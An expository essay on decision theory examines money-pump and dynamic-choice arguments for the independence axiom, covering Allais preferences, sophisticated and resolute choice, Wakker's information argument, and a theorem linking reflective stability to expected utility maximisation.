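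Ruling out the preference reversals described in the first row is not enough to establish expected utility theory. Gustafsson proves that an agent can have a complete and continuous ordering, avoid these reversals, and still not maximise expected utility. If the third row is ruled out as well, an agent with such an ordering must maximise expected utility. He needs the fourth row only to defend the "exactly when" form of independence, which is logically stronger than the form the theory requires.

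Most of the extra assumptions make no difference to the risk-weighted agent, which has a complete ordering and always counts a lottery as worse when one of its outcomes gets worse. They do matter for crude maximin, which ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome. A maximin agent prefers S to R but becomes indifferent once both come with the same chance of getting nothing, so it violates independence. It never reverses a preference, however, because if S's worst outcome is better than R's, it is still at least as good after both are mixed with Z. The basic pump therefore doesn't work against the agent, and the extended pump relies on a principle that the agent rejects. It avoids the pumps by being indifferent between a 1% chance and a 99% chance of a million, which counts against maximin.

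### The premises and who rejects them

Reduction, separability and dynamic consistency together imply independence. An agent that has a complete ordering and violates independence must therefore violate at least one of the three, and critics of the argument disagree about which one to give up.

The economist Uzi Segal gives up reduction, so his agent can value a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Its preference between plans therefore need not match its preference between mixtures. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction, but that without it, it is awkward to work out what to do in a decision tree. She suggests that this is why few others have followed Segal.

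Machina and McClennen reject separability. Machina holds that a risk the agent has already run still counts, so at the choice point the agent should still compare lottery A with lottery B. McClennen defends resolute choice. Both kinds of agent take S, keep to their plan and pay no fees. Gustafsson replies that every version of resolute choice is implausible. Garrabrant's updateless agent also rejects separability.

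Sophisticated agents keep separability and give up dynamic consistency. In Raiffa's example, with a million as the fixed prize, such an agent would announce R at 8:55 because it knows it will choose R at 9:05, even though it would commit itself to S if it could. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed a weaker requirement for such agents, *behavioural consistency*, which is met if the agent carries out whatever plan it adopts. Gustafsson's pump directly challenges this response.

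A less obvious premise is that the same outcome can appear at different places in a tree, or in different trees. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that this is always possible. Outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, and some agents may care about what they chose along the way. For them, getting a million after turning down a gamble is a different outcome from getting a million with no choice to make, so the trees that the argument needs may not exist. Schwarz suggests running the argument only for an agent that cares about nothing but money. If a decision rule costs that agent money it could have kept, the rule is wrong for that agent, and so can't be the correct rule for everyone. He admits that this would rule out many rivals to expected utility without proving that expected utility is correct.

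## The theorem that reflectively stable agents maximise expected utility

Gustafsson's pumps work only on an agent that has preferences and would rather keep a small fee than pay it. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for expected utility without either assumption. The post asks why losing money should matter to an agent that doesn't care about money, or that likes going round in circles, as a traveller between three cities might. It also objects that some of the other arguments assume something too close to their conclusion. For example, the complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, already assumes that the agent has a utility function.

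The post's own theorem concerns only behaviour. It shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its acts depend only on the lotteries it can choose from and it would always be content to hand over to a successor that acts as it does.

### Scenarios and successors

A *scenario* is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action open to the agent. Every scenario has the same number of actions, which is at least two, and an action has no features besides its place on the list. The agent responds to a scenario by assigning a probability to each action, and it may assign probability 1 to a single action. An agent with two actions can therefore end up with either lottery or any mixture of them. The set of possible outcomes is finite.

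The first axiom, which the post calls *consequentialism*, is that the list alone determines how likely the agent is to take each action. An agent violates it if its response also depends on how it came to face the list. The axiom is closer to separability than to Hammond's condition of the same name. Some very odd agents satisfy it, including one that always takes the first action and one that takes whichever action has an expected value closest to 12.

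The second axiom concerns a *succession setup*, in which the retiring head of an organisation must choose a successor from several candidates. The successor will face one of a number of scenarios. The head knows the probability of each scenario, which is the same whoever takes over. Averaging what a candidate would do across the scenarios gives one lottery for that candidate. The head therefore chooses from a list of lotteries, one per candidate, so the choice of successor is itself a scenario.

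Call a candidate successor *valid* if, in every scenario of the setup, it leads to the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would. The leader is *reflectively stable* if, in every setup with at least one valid candidate, it ends up with the overall lottery that a valid candidate would give it. This is weaker than requiring the leader to always pick a successor that acts exactly as it would. The theorem uses the weaker definition because there may be no such successor, or several, and because two different actions can lead to the same lottery.

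Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives a more general definition, in which an agent is stable "in some regard" if it would build only successors that think similarly in that regard. His example of instability is an agent that accepts anything with a high enough expected utility. It would approve of a successor like itself, but it might equally approve of one that maximises. The theorem's definition depends only on the lotteries that successors lead to, not on how they think.

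### The Allais tree as a succession

Suppose the leader ranks lotteries by risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², and has two candidates for successor. There is an 89% chance that both of the successor's actions lead to 1 million, and an 11% chance that it must choose between S, the sure million, and R, the 10/11 chance of 5 million. One candidate would take R and the other S.

If the leader faced S and R itself, it would take R, which it values at 1.65, compared with 1 for S. So the candidate who takes R is the valid one. But the leader has to choose before anyone knows which scenario will come up. At that point, the candidate who takes R gives it lottery B, worth 0.9901, and the candidate who takes S gives it lottery A, worth 1, so it appoints the candidate who takes S.

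The leader has replaced itself with an agent that will do something the leader would not have done, so the leader isn't reflectively stable. This example doesn't involve a dealer or a fee.

If the fixed prize is nothing, the same leader is content with a successor like itself, because the candidate who takes R then gives the leader lottery D, which the leader prefers to C. But the definition covers every setup, so a single failure makes the leader unstable.

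### Two setups with the same list

The main step in the proof, Lemma 1, shows that many other kinds of agent have the same problem. Let d be a shift of probability between outcomes, such as moving ten percentage points from "1 million" to "5 million". Suppose a leader ends up with lottery K in one scenario and lottery L in another. By the lemma, if the leader is reflectively stable and could have had K + d in the first scenario, then it could not have had L − d in the second. In other words, a reflectively stable leader never turns down a shift in one scenario and the reverse of that shift in another.

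To prove this, suppose that both K + d and L − d were available. Construct two succession setups, each with two equally likely scenarios. Both setups include the scenario in which the leader gets K. In Setup 1, the other scenario is the one in which the leader gets L. In Setup 2, every action in the other scenario leads to L − d.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Setup 1 | K or L (valid) | K or L − d |
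| Setup 2 | K + d or L − d | K or L − d (valid) |
| Overall lottery in both setups | ½K + ½L | ½K + ½(L − d) |

The d's cancel for the first candidate in Setup 2, so the leader sees the same list of overall lotteries in both setups. By the first axiom, it must respond the same way to both. But the valid candidate comes first in Setup 1 and second in Setup 2, and the two overall lotteries differ, so the leader ends up with the wrong lottery in at least one setup. If there are more than two actions, the extra candidates can have matching lotteries in both setups, and the argument is unchanged. The argument also works if the two shifts have different sizes, because an agent can shrink the larger one by randomising.

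The Allais pattern violates the lemma. The risk-weighted leader takes R when offered S and R, and takes A when offered A and B. B is A with an 11% chance of S replaced by an 11% chance of R, so the leader has turned down a move from R towards S in one scenario and a move from S towards R in the other.

With these choices, the leader in both setups chooses between "half R, half A" and "half R, half B". It values the first at 1.118 and the second at 1.156, so it picks the second. In Setup 2, that is what a stable leader would do. In Setup 1, it means appointing someone who will take B, although the leader would have taken A.

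The lemma also implies that a stable leader never randomises between different lotteries. If it did, it could have moved slightly towards either one, so a shift and its reverse would both be available in the same scenario. Machina's mother, for example, would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it outright to Abbie or Ben. Suppose she is choosing a babysitter, and there is a 50% chance that Ben will get the treat regardless and a 50% chance that the babysitter will decide who gets it. A babysitter like her would toss a coin, leaving Abbie with only a 25% chance. If the mother wants the children to have equal chances overall, she will prefer a babysitter who would give the treat to Abbie. This seems sensible, but it means she is not reflectively stable in the theorem's sense.

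### How the utilities appear

The rest of the proof is geometric and uses the set of all shifts that a stable leader could have made but didn't, across all possible scenarios. Lemma 2 shows that this set is *convex*, meaning that if it contains two shifts, it also contains every weighted average of them.

Suppose the leader turned down shift d in one scenario and shift e in another. We can construct a setup in which these scenarios have probabilities p and 1 − p, with one valid candidate and one candidate who would accept both shifts. The two candidates' overall lotteries differ by pd + (1 − p)e. A stable leader ends up with the valid candidate's lottery, so it has also turned down this average shift. The average can't be zero, because d and e would then point in opposite directions, which Lemma 1 excludes.

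With three outcomes, lotteries are points in a triangle and shifts are arrows between them. The arrows that the leader turned down form one convex set. Their reverses form another, and the two sets have no arrow in common, by Lemma 1. A flat boundary can separate any two convex sets that don't overlap, by the *hyperplane separation theorem*. The boundary is a straight line for arrows in the triangle, and a *hyperplane*, the higher-dimensional equivalent, when there are more outcomes. Both sets contain arbitrarily short arrows, since an agent that could have made a shift could also have made a tiny fraction of it, so the boundary must pass through the zero arrow.

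Let u be the arrow perpendicular to this boundary that points away from the shifts the leader turned down. In every scenario, the lottery the leader ends up with lies at least as far along u as any other lottery it could have had. The arrow has one component for each outcome, and a lottery's position along u is the sum of each outcome's probability times that outcome's component. This sum is the lottery's expected utility, with the components of u as the utilities.

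There is only one such direction. Suppose there were two, u and v, of equal length. Start from a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, and construct a scenario in which one action moves it slightly along u and another moves it equally far along v. The agent would have to take the first action to go as far as possible along u and the second to go as far as possible along v, but it can't take both.

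Utilities that come from a direction have a fixed zero and unit. They sum to zero because shifting probability between outcomes never changes the total probability, and the length of the arrow can be set to 1. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, 1 million and 5 million become about −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The author considers the usual freedom to rescale utilities an artefact of writing them as numbers, and thinks that using directions also removes the temptation to suppose that utilities could be infinite. However, the proof needs a finite number of outcomes, and the author accepts that it can't handle problems such as infinite ethics.

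### Ties and the converse

The theorem requires an expected utility maximiser to break ties consistently. Suppose its utilities for the three prizes are 0, 1 and 1.1, so that it finds S and R equally good. If it took S over R on one occasion and R over S on another, it would have turned down a shift and its reverse, which Lemma 1 forbids. This is stricter than the ordinary understanding, on which an indifferent agent may choose either option, perhaps by tossing a coin or by taking whichever comes first on the list.

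The author finds the tie-breaking rule by repeating the separation argument inside the boundary. This gives a second direction, perpendicular to the first, which breaks ties left by the first. A third direction breaks any ties that remain, and so on. The number of directions is one less than the number of outcomes, so there are two for the three Allais prizes. For example, the agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1 might break ties in favour of the lower chance of nothing. It would then choose S over R, A over B and C over D.

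An "expected utility maximiser" in this theorem is therefore an agent that maximises one expected utility, breaks ties with a second, and so on until a single lottery is left. Such an agent satisfies independence but is never indifferent between two different lotteries. It therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires indifference at some probability. The theorem also excludes an agent that claims to find everything equally good and acts arbitrarily.

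The converse, Lemma 5, is that all maximisers of this kind are reflectively stable. In each scenario, a valid candidate gets at least as much expected utility as any rival. A candidate's overall expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities in the scenarios, so the valid candidate also does at least as well overall. If a rival ties with it overall, the two must tie in every scenario with positive probability, and the same reasoning then applies to the second utility.

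The risk-weighted leader fails because its values don't average in this way. In the Allais succession, averaging its values across the two scenarios would give the candidate who takes R a score of 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.65, or about 1.07, and the candidate who takes S a score of 1. But the leader prefers the candidate who takes S when it compares their overall lotteries.

### Plan-followers fall outside the theorem

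The theorem's premises are close to those of the derivation from separability, dynamic consistency and reduction. The first axiom corresponds to separability and reflective stability to dynamic consistency, while the leader's choice among overall lotteries assumes reduction. Anyone who rejects separability will therefore reject the first axiom. Hammond's theorem combines similar conditions.

A resolute leader with the same risk-weighted ordering would keep to its plan and take S if the fixed prize were a million. The candidate who takes S is now the valid one, and the leader appoints it. If the fixed prize were nothing, the leader would take R itself, and it appoints the candidate who takes R. It doesn't want to replace itself in either version of the tree. But its choice from the same list, S and R, depends on a prize it didn't get. That violates the first axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply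 to this leader.

The two setups in the proof of Lemma 1 also cause no trouble for a resolute agent. In Setup 1, it compares complete plans. The best plan, worth 1.156, is to take R in one scenario and B in the other, even though the agent would take A if it only ever had to choose between A and B. The candidate who takes R and B is therefore valid in both setups, and the leader appoints that candidate each time.

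The theorem doesn't apply to an updateless agent for the same reason, since what the agent does after an observation depends on the policy it chose before. *Closest stable alternative preferences* describes a third such agent, which keeps track of its past decisions and follows its preferences except when a violation of transitivity or independence would make it worse off. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent either, because its behaviour depends on its history.

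The paper presents both axioms as expressions of a single idea, that agents would choose to behave as they do. That idea is a good reason to require reflective stability. It is much less clear why it should make an agent's behaviour depend only on the current list, since an agent that remembers its plans can also choose to keep behaving as it does.

The theorem does count against violating independence while considering only what can still happen, because an agent that does this will reject a successor like itself in some possible setup. Foresight alone does not make such an agent stable, since the leader in these setups knows what each candidate would do.

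But the theorem doesn't show that the leader would choose an expected utility maximiser instead. Only the leader has to satisfy the first axiom, and the post allows candidates that don't. The risk-weighted leader could appoint a resolute successor with the same ordering of lotteries. On Yudkowsky's definition, the leader would then be unstable with regard to its choice rule but could be stable with regard to its ordering.

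It even has a reason to prefer a resolute successor. It wants its successor to take S when the fixed prize is a million and R when the fixed prize is nothing, but an expected utility maximiser takes the same option in both cases. A leader that had to appoint a successor before learning the fixed prize, and that wanted the best plan for whichever tree came up, would find a resolute successor more useful than an expected utility maximiser.

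### The requirement to be stable in every setup

The definition of reflective stability covers every setup that anyone could construct, however unlikely, so an agent can be unstable in this sense and have little reason to change. In the Allais succession with a million as the fixed prize, for example, the risk-weighted leader replaces itself only if the chance that the successor has to choose between S and R is below 22/101, or about 22%. Above that, it prefers the candidate who takes R, as it would if it were choosing. Its gain from replacing itself is largest at almost exactly the standard 11% chance, where it is about 0.0099 on a scale where a certain million is worth 1.

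These figures are for one pair of lotteries, and a leader that made many such appointments could lose more. *Closest stable alternative preferences* argues more generally that the pressure to behave like an expected utility maximiser grows as an agent becomes more likely to meet situations that penalise other behaviour.

The setups also require that the choice of successor can't affect which scenario comes up. Without this condition, even an expected utility maximiser might not want a successor like itself. For example, a ruler whose enemies are watching the appointment might prefer someone more vengeful, to make an attack less likely. The converse of the theorem, that expected utility maximisers are reflectively stable, holds only because the setups exclude such cases. "Reflectively stable" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it would for an agent whose design others can see and respond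 to.

The author doesn't claim that the theorem explains how people behave, since people rarely choose their own successors. The author also doesn't regard the Allais pattern as a counterexample, arguing that people are plainly not rational and that a theory which described them accurately would fail as a theory of rationality. This doesn't adequately answer Buchak, who claims that people with such preferences need not be making a mistake.

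The author hopes that something like the theorem applies to thinking. A person forms a plan, then sees something they couldn't have predicted, then acts on both, so choosing a thought is a little like choosing the agent one will be a moment later. The author lists several problems with the comparison. People don't survey the whole decision tree before they think, they can care about the thoughts themselves, and they have to work out the relevant lotteries rather than being given them.

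### What counts as an outcome

The main objection in the comments under the post is that the first axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, outcomes include the action that led to them, as in "I climb the mountain and the weather is sunny". Any preference about actions is then also a preference about outcomes, so the axiom excludes almost nothing. If outcomes are only the consequences of actions, the axiom is false of many agents, because someone can want to climb a mountain for its own sake.

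In a similar exchange about the post *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, one participant proposed that the truth of any proposition could count as a consequence, including the proposition that one climbs a mountain. The author replied that this would make consequentialism vacuous.

The theorem's author replies that an outcome in the proof is a member of a finite set, with no meaning of its own. But the proof requires every scenario to be possible, so any action must be able to lead to any outcome. If climbing is an action and "I don't climb, and it is sunny" is an outcome, then in some scenario climbing would be certain to result in not having climbed. One therefore has to define outcomes so that no such contradiction can arise. The theorem then applies only to agents that are reflectively stable consequentialists with respect to outcomes defined that way.

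This reply answers the charge of triviality, because Jeffrey's outcomes don't meet the requirement. The commenter likewise observes that the combination in the climbing example is logically impossible on Jeffrey's theory.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer. The author suggests treating actions as something very basic and always available, such as signals to the muscles, so that climbing a mountain becomes a consequence. The commenter answers that decision theorists usually mean something more like taking an umbrella, which isn't always possible, and that people can value even simple movements for their own sake. A dancer, or a passenger after a long flight, may want to move her legs whatever happens as a result. The author concedes that it is probably not unreasonable to care directly about one's actions and to count them as part of the outcomes, but says that doing so "does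 break the theorem". The author thinks theorems that consider only behaviour are not enough to describe human values.

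## Predicting one's own later choices

The money pumps and the succession setups cause trouble for agents that violate independence and choose only by what can still happen. Some critics of independence keep that way of choosing but have the agent predict what it will do at each later point. Such an agent, called sophisticated, rules out every plan it would abandon and adopts the best plan that remains.

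Etchart-Vincent illustrates this with Hammond's example of a potential addict, which involves no chance events. A man can abstain from alcohol, drink for a while and then stop, or drink until he is addicted. He likes the second plan best, but once he starts he won't stop. If he is naive, he starts drinking, intending to stop later, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he sees that his only real options are abstinence and addiction, so he abstains. He ends up better off than the naive drinker, but he doesn't get the outcome he likes best.

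### Backward induction on the Allais tree

When the fixed prize is 1 million, the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² foresees that it would take R. Working backwards, it can treat the later choice as R, so the whole tree is equivalent to lottery B, worth 0.9901. The plan "take S" would give lottery A, worth 1, but the agent has ruled it out because it knows it wouldn't follow it.

The agent would therefore accept a sure prize with a utility of 0.995 instead of the tree. This is why it pays the fee in Gustafsson's pump to have R removed, although only its own later preference prevents it from taking S and getting the full million without paying.

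### Keeping to a plan and still losing

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they later abandon. They do keep to their plans. The agent above plans to pay to have R removed, does so, and never pays to reverse the decision.

In a comment, Elliott Thornley objected that this isn't enough, because the agent still knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, which is a money pump on the usual definition. The essay's author agreed and added a note conceding that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not, but kept the narrower claim that nobody can exploit a sophisticated agent through a series of trades that it accepts one at a time and later regrets.

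The original claim had precedents. McClennen wrote in 1990, about money pumps in general, that the sophisticated chooser "manages to avoid being pumped". Rabinowicz quotes this and says he once argued something similar. Foresight does stop any pump that relies on the agent not anticipating the next offer. A dealer can profit from a sophisticated agent only by charging it to avoid a later choice.

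Foresight also limits how much the agent can lose. The sophisticated agent will pay at most 0.0099 to avoid the choice, while the naive agent may also pay the much larger fee for moving the dealer's switch back to R. Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, even for naive agents, because people stop trading once they notice what is happening and competition between dealers would drive the fees towards zero.

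### Turning down free information

The same agent will sometimes refuse free information relevant to its situation. Suppose someone has already drawn a ball from Raiffa's urn and covered it. The agent must make a binding choice between S and R, and the choice will take effect only if the ball is white. It may look at the ball before choosing.

If the agent doesn't look, it chooses S and holds lottery A, worth 1. If it looks and sees a white ball, it will choose R, so looking amounts to holding lottery B, worth 0.9901. It therefore prefers not to look and would pay up to 0.0099 to keep the ball covered.

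Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) generalises this. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X, but prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". If it learns before choosing that it will not get Z, it will take Y. It therefore ends up with the mixture with Y if it gets the information, and with the mixture with X, which it prefers, if it declines. Expected utility maximisers never have this reason to decline free information. Wakker concludes that an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence.

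The conclusion is slightly too strong. Crude maximin is a counterexample to Wakker's claim that the argument is much the same when indifference replaces one of the two preferences. When the fixed prize is nothing, a maximin agent rates its prospects the same whether or not it will learn about the chance event, so it has no reason to avoid the information.

Wakker says he assumes only that the agent will later choose what it then prefers, and that it can foresee this. He denies assuming dynamic consistency, which would make his argument circular. The agent doesn't have to approve of its later choice, and it declines the information because it disapproves. Wakker also assumes that the information changes nothing else the agent cares about. If someone avoids news out of fear or to escape responsibility, he would add these concerns to the description of the problem. He admits that this can make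 his defence look circular, since a defender could explain away any violation of independence in the same way. He therefore allows that one may read the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

In *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (1989), the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel points out that the result depends on a single chance event settling both mixtures. If a separate die settled each one, the information could help the agent choose between them. If Z were better than both X and Y, an informed agent could pick whichever mixture was going to yield Z. It would miss Z only if neither mixture yielded it, so an agent that violates independence might still welcome the information. Separate dice wouldn't help in the Allais tree, because the safe plan pays a million whatever happens. Sobel still thinks that, given Wakker's argument, people who defend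 violations of independence should look closely at when it is reasonable to refuse free information.

### Whether the refusal is reasonable

Buchak accepts that agents like hers will sometimes refuse free information, and argues that this can be rational because information can lead an agent to do something that turns out badly. In the urn example, looking creates a 1% chance that the agent will see a white ball, take R and get nothing instead of a million. Before looking, the agent gives that risk more weight than the added chance of 5 million.

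A broader reply is that refusing to look is just a way of choosing A over B. If it is reasonable to prefer A, it is also reasonable to act on that preference by leaving the ball covered. Wakker concedes something close to this in his answer to the commentaries, where he finds some "triviality" in the observation that an agent prefers beforehand what it prefers beforehand.

However, an agent choosing between A and B has to give up one of them, while an agent that looks at the ball could still take S. It refuses to look only because it expects to act against its present wishes. An agent with the same ordering that was sure to take S would lose nothing by looking. The refusal therefore counts against combining a violation of independence with separability, and gives no separate reason to reject the ordering.

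In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey observes that even an expected utility maximiser would pay nothing to see the ball, because its colour is unrelated to whether R will pay off and so never changes that agent's choice. So Wakker's argument doesn't show that violators give up something valuable by refusing. Kelsey also describes a person who may carry a gene that will kill them at about 40, and who declines a test because they don't want to live with the certainty of an early death. He finds it hard to call this irrational, even if the result wouldn't change what the person could do. Wakker replies that the knowledge would change how good the person's life was, so the case breaks his assumption that nothing else changes. The agent at the urn can't give this excuse, because it cares only about the prizes.

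### Seidenfeld's substitution argument

In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, Teddy Seidenfeld (1988) considers two ways of allowing choices like Allais's. One can give up independence and keep a complete ordering, or keep independence and leave some options unranked. He favors the second, arguing that giving up independence makes sequential choices incoherent even when the agent has foresight.

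His argument relies on the principle that if an agent will find two options equally good when it reaches a choice, replacing one with the other should not affect which plans are acceptable at the start. The sophisticated agent violates this principle in the Allais tree. Let M be a sure sum of money with a utility of 1.653, which makes it as good as R when the agent compares them directly. In the original tree, the agent foresees taking R and prefers a sure million to the tree. If M replaces R, the agent foresees taking M, and the tree gives an 89% chance of 1 million and an 11% chance of M. This is worth 1 + 0.0121 × 0.653, or about 1.008, so the agent now prefers the tree to a sure million.

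McClennen objected that the principle begs the question. R and M are equally good on their own, but inferring that they are equally good as parts of a larger gamble requires something like independence, and the risk-weighted agent denies that they are. It dislikes R in the tree because R, unlike M, adds a small chance of getting nothing where a million would otherwise have been certain. Seidenfeld responded with a separate proof of the principle, but Rabinowicz disputes that proof in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. Unless the proof succeeds, McClennen's objection seems right, and the example merely redescribes the agent's violation of independence.

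Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Decisions Without Ordering*, also favour relaxing the ordering requirement, and argue that independence is needed to prevent a form of Dutch book in sequential problems. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument but offers a related one based on sure losses. It acknowledges that some people deny that such losses matter, and examines Seidenfeld's argument with them in mind. The money pump already shows that the sophisticated agent can suffer a sure loss, so the case against that agent doesn't depend on the substitution principle.

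### Behavioural consistency and wise choice

Karni and Safra did not claim that violators could always follow the plan they liked best. In earlier work on English auctions, in which bidders raise the price until only one is left, they had found that dynamic consistency was equivalent to independence. According to Wakker, dynamic consistency here means roughly that a bidder doesn't prefer in advance a bidding plan she knows she won't follow. Behavioural consistency is weaker because she may prefer such a plan, as long as she doesn't adopt it.

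Etchart-Vincent compares this to a game between the agent's successive selves, each making the best choice it can given what it predicts the later ones will do. This is a sensible way for an agent to manage a conflict that it can't remove. Backward induction is easier than comparing every complete plan, and the few experiments she cites suggest that people satisfy separability much better than dynamic consistency.

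An agent that foresees its later choices still can't carry out every plan it likes. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider someone who prefers a coin toss between X and Y to either one. If she also prefers X to Y, she will want X instead whenever the coin selects Y. Machina's mother has this problem if she slightly prefers giving the treat to Ben, because she would never accept a toss that selected Abbie. A sophisticated mother who couldn't bind herself to the coin would give the treat to Ben. Dekel and colleagues explain that one way to avoid such cases is to require that an agent never prefer a mixture to both of its parts. The cautious risk-weighted agent meets this requirement but still can't carry out its favourite plan in the Allais tree.

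Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposes *wise choice*, a policy that combines foresight with preferences that can adjust to a plan once the agent has adopted it. Suppose adopting the plan "take S" makes S more attractive to the agent later. If the change outweighs R's advantage of 0.653, the agent can predict that it will take S, and the tree is worth 1. If the change is too small, the agent predicts that it will take R and plans accordingly.

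Wise choice rejects separability because the agent's later preferences depend on the plan it adopted. It also rejects the assumption that a decision tree is equivalent to a single choice among all its complete plans, because the plan that looks best may be unavailable if the agent's preferences won't adjust enough for the agent to follow through. Wise choice answers the money pump when the preferences adjust enough, but by then the agent no longer chooses in the way the pump exploits.

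### Binding oneself and changing oneself

Before the draw, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.0099 to ensure that it takes S. It could sign a contract, hand the choice to someone with fixed instructions, or alter its own choice rule. Each of these would turn lottery B into lottery A without requiring the agent to change how it ranks lotteries.

The arrangement also has to hold after the agent changes its mind. Once it has drawn a white ball, the agent would pay up to 0.653 to be free to take R. A contract that it could cancel for less would be worthless, and an agent with foresight wouldn't buy it. The agent needs a low-cost commitment with a penalty above 0.653 for breaking it.

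People use commitment devices, such as the savings clubs and weight-loss groups that Etchart-Vincent mentions. She counts their costs as a subtler kind of money pump, since a person who could keep to the plan without them wouldn't need to pay a subscription. She expects competition to keep a dealer's profits small, and competition would also make commitment cheap. An agent that could buy commitment for almost nothing would lose very little, but it would have almost no reason to leave its later choices unbound.

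The effort of working out what to commit to may be a greater obstacle. Irving LaValle, another commentator on Wakker's paper, takes the result to favour choosing a complete plan in advance, but warns that the number of plans grows very quickly in decision trees with many stages. An agent might reasonably leave some choices open if the effort of planning them all would outweigh the possible gain.

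A sophisticated agent is therefore reflectively stable only in some cases. It has no reason to change when its plans and later choices agree, as they do in the Allais tree when the fixed prize is nothing. When they conflict, it will bind itself or alter its later choices if it would lose less by doing so than by leaving the conflict in place. If it can do neither, it stays as it is and takes the gamble, although at the start it would have preferred to be an agent that takes the million.

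## Following a plan chosen at the start

The sophisticated agent pays to avoid the choice between S and R only because it expects to take R. If it could rely on itself to take S, it would have no reason to pay. McClennen and Machina both argue that an agent can rely on itself in this way, and that separability is the premise to reject. Their agents carry out the plan they ranked highest at the start, even if they would choose differently in the same situation with no history.

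### McClennen's resolve and Machina's rule

McClennen set out resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker 1997) breaks it into four steps. The agent lists every complete plan the tree allows, works out the final lottery each plan leads to, picks the plan with the best lottery, and follows it throughout. Working out the final lotteries relies on reduction, and following the plan is dynamic consistency, so the agent gives up only separability. *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray 1999) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves".

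Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gets the same behaviour by making the preference itself depend on history. Suppose the agent had a probability p of reaching a choice between X and Y, and would otherwise have received Z. If V is its index of lotteries, then once it reaches the choice,

it ranks X above Y exactly when V(X with probability p, otherwise Z) is higher than V(Y with probability p, otherwise Z).

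The agent compares the whole tree with X in it to the whole tree with Y in it, including the part that can no longer happen. A McClennen agent may be drawn to R and have to choose S anyway, whereas a Machina agent prefers S in this tree.

### Taking the sure million

In the Allais tree with a million as the fixed prize, choosing S makes the whole tree lottery A, and choosing R makes it lottery B. The risk-weighted agent prefers A, so under Machina's rule it still prefers S after drawing the white ball. If the fixed prize is nothing, it compares C with D and takes R.

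The rule can greatly change how cautious the agent is. In a direct choice, this agent would swap a sure million for a gamble between 5 million and nothing if the chance of nothing was below about 29%. After drawing the white ball, with a million as the fixed prize, it would accept the swap only if that chance was below about 5%. R has a 9% chance of nothing, so the agent would accept it in a direct choice but refuses it here.

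Gustafsson's basic pump now fails. The agent knows it will turn down the exchange of S for R, so it refuses to pay the dealer to go away and keeps its full million.

His pump for agents who show only the Allais pattern also fails, though for a less obvious reason. A fair coin gives the agent lottery C on heads and lottery B on tails, and the dealer will then offer to replace C with D or B with A, for two small fees. Ignoring the fees, the agent has four plans:

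| Plan | Value to the risk-weighted agent |
|---|---|
| Keep C on heads, keep B on tails | 0.3050 |
| Take D on heads, take A on tails | 0.3050 |
| Take D on heads, keep B on tails | 0.3070 |
| Keep C on heads, take A on tails | 0.3080 |

An agent that judges each offer afresh accepts both exchanges, so it pays fees for nothing. The plan-following agent accepts only on tails. If each fee lowers utility by 0.003, this plan is worth 0.3062, still better than refusing every offer. The dealer earns its fees half the time, but the agent gets a lottery it prefers in return.

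*On The Independence Axiom* gives an everyday example of resolute choice, in which an investor picks whatever strategy makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run and then sticks to it. The idea comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research programme associated with Ole Peters. But when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the essay's rule amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. An investor who did that would make the same bets by judging each one afresh and wouldn't need resolve, which weakens the example. The essay's point is that the effective utility function changes from one kind of process to another, but this doesn't show that the investor's plans and later choices ever conflict.

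### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. His objections to two of them form a dilemma.

If the agent still prefers R when it draws the white ball, it takes S against its own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. He attributes this version to the philosopher David Gauthier and to Buchak.

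Suppose instead that adopting the plan has made the agent prefer S, which is how Gustafsson reads McClennen. The agent then avoids the money pump only by changing its preferences. Gustafsson thinks this supports money-pump arguments, because the need to change suggests that something was wrong with the old preferences.

He adds that if an agent can change its preferences by adopting a plan, the decision tree should include that change as a further option, which might have a cost. The risk-weighted agent gains only 0.0099 from being able to carry out the plan "take S". If changing its preferences cost more than that, it wouldn't change them, and the dealer could exploit it as before. He makes the same objection to the idea that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. The agent would need a means of binding itself, as Odysseus needed a rope to be tied to the mast.

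A defender of Machina's rule can reply that the agent's preferences were always over whole plans. The agent preferred A to B before the draw, and it still does. It preferred R to S only in a different tree, which consisted of that choice alone.

This seems a good answer to the objection that the agent has changed its preferences. The agent keeps both of the preferences under attack, A over B and D over C. It lacks the naive agent's preference for R after the white ball, but that was never part of the Allais pattern. Nobody can charge the agent for adopting a plan either, since it performs no such act. Its ordering and the tree already settle what it will do.

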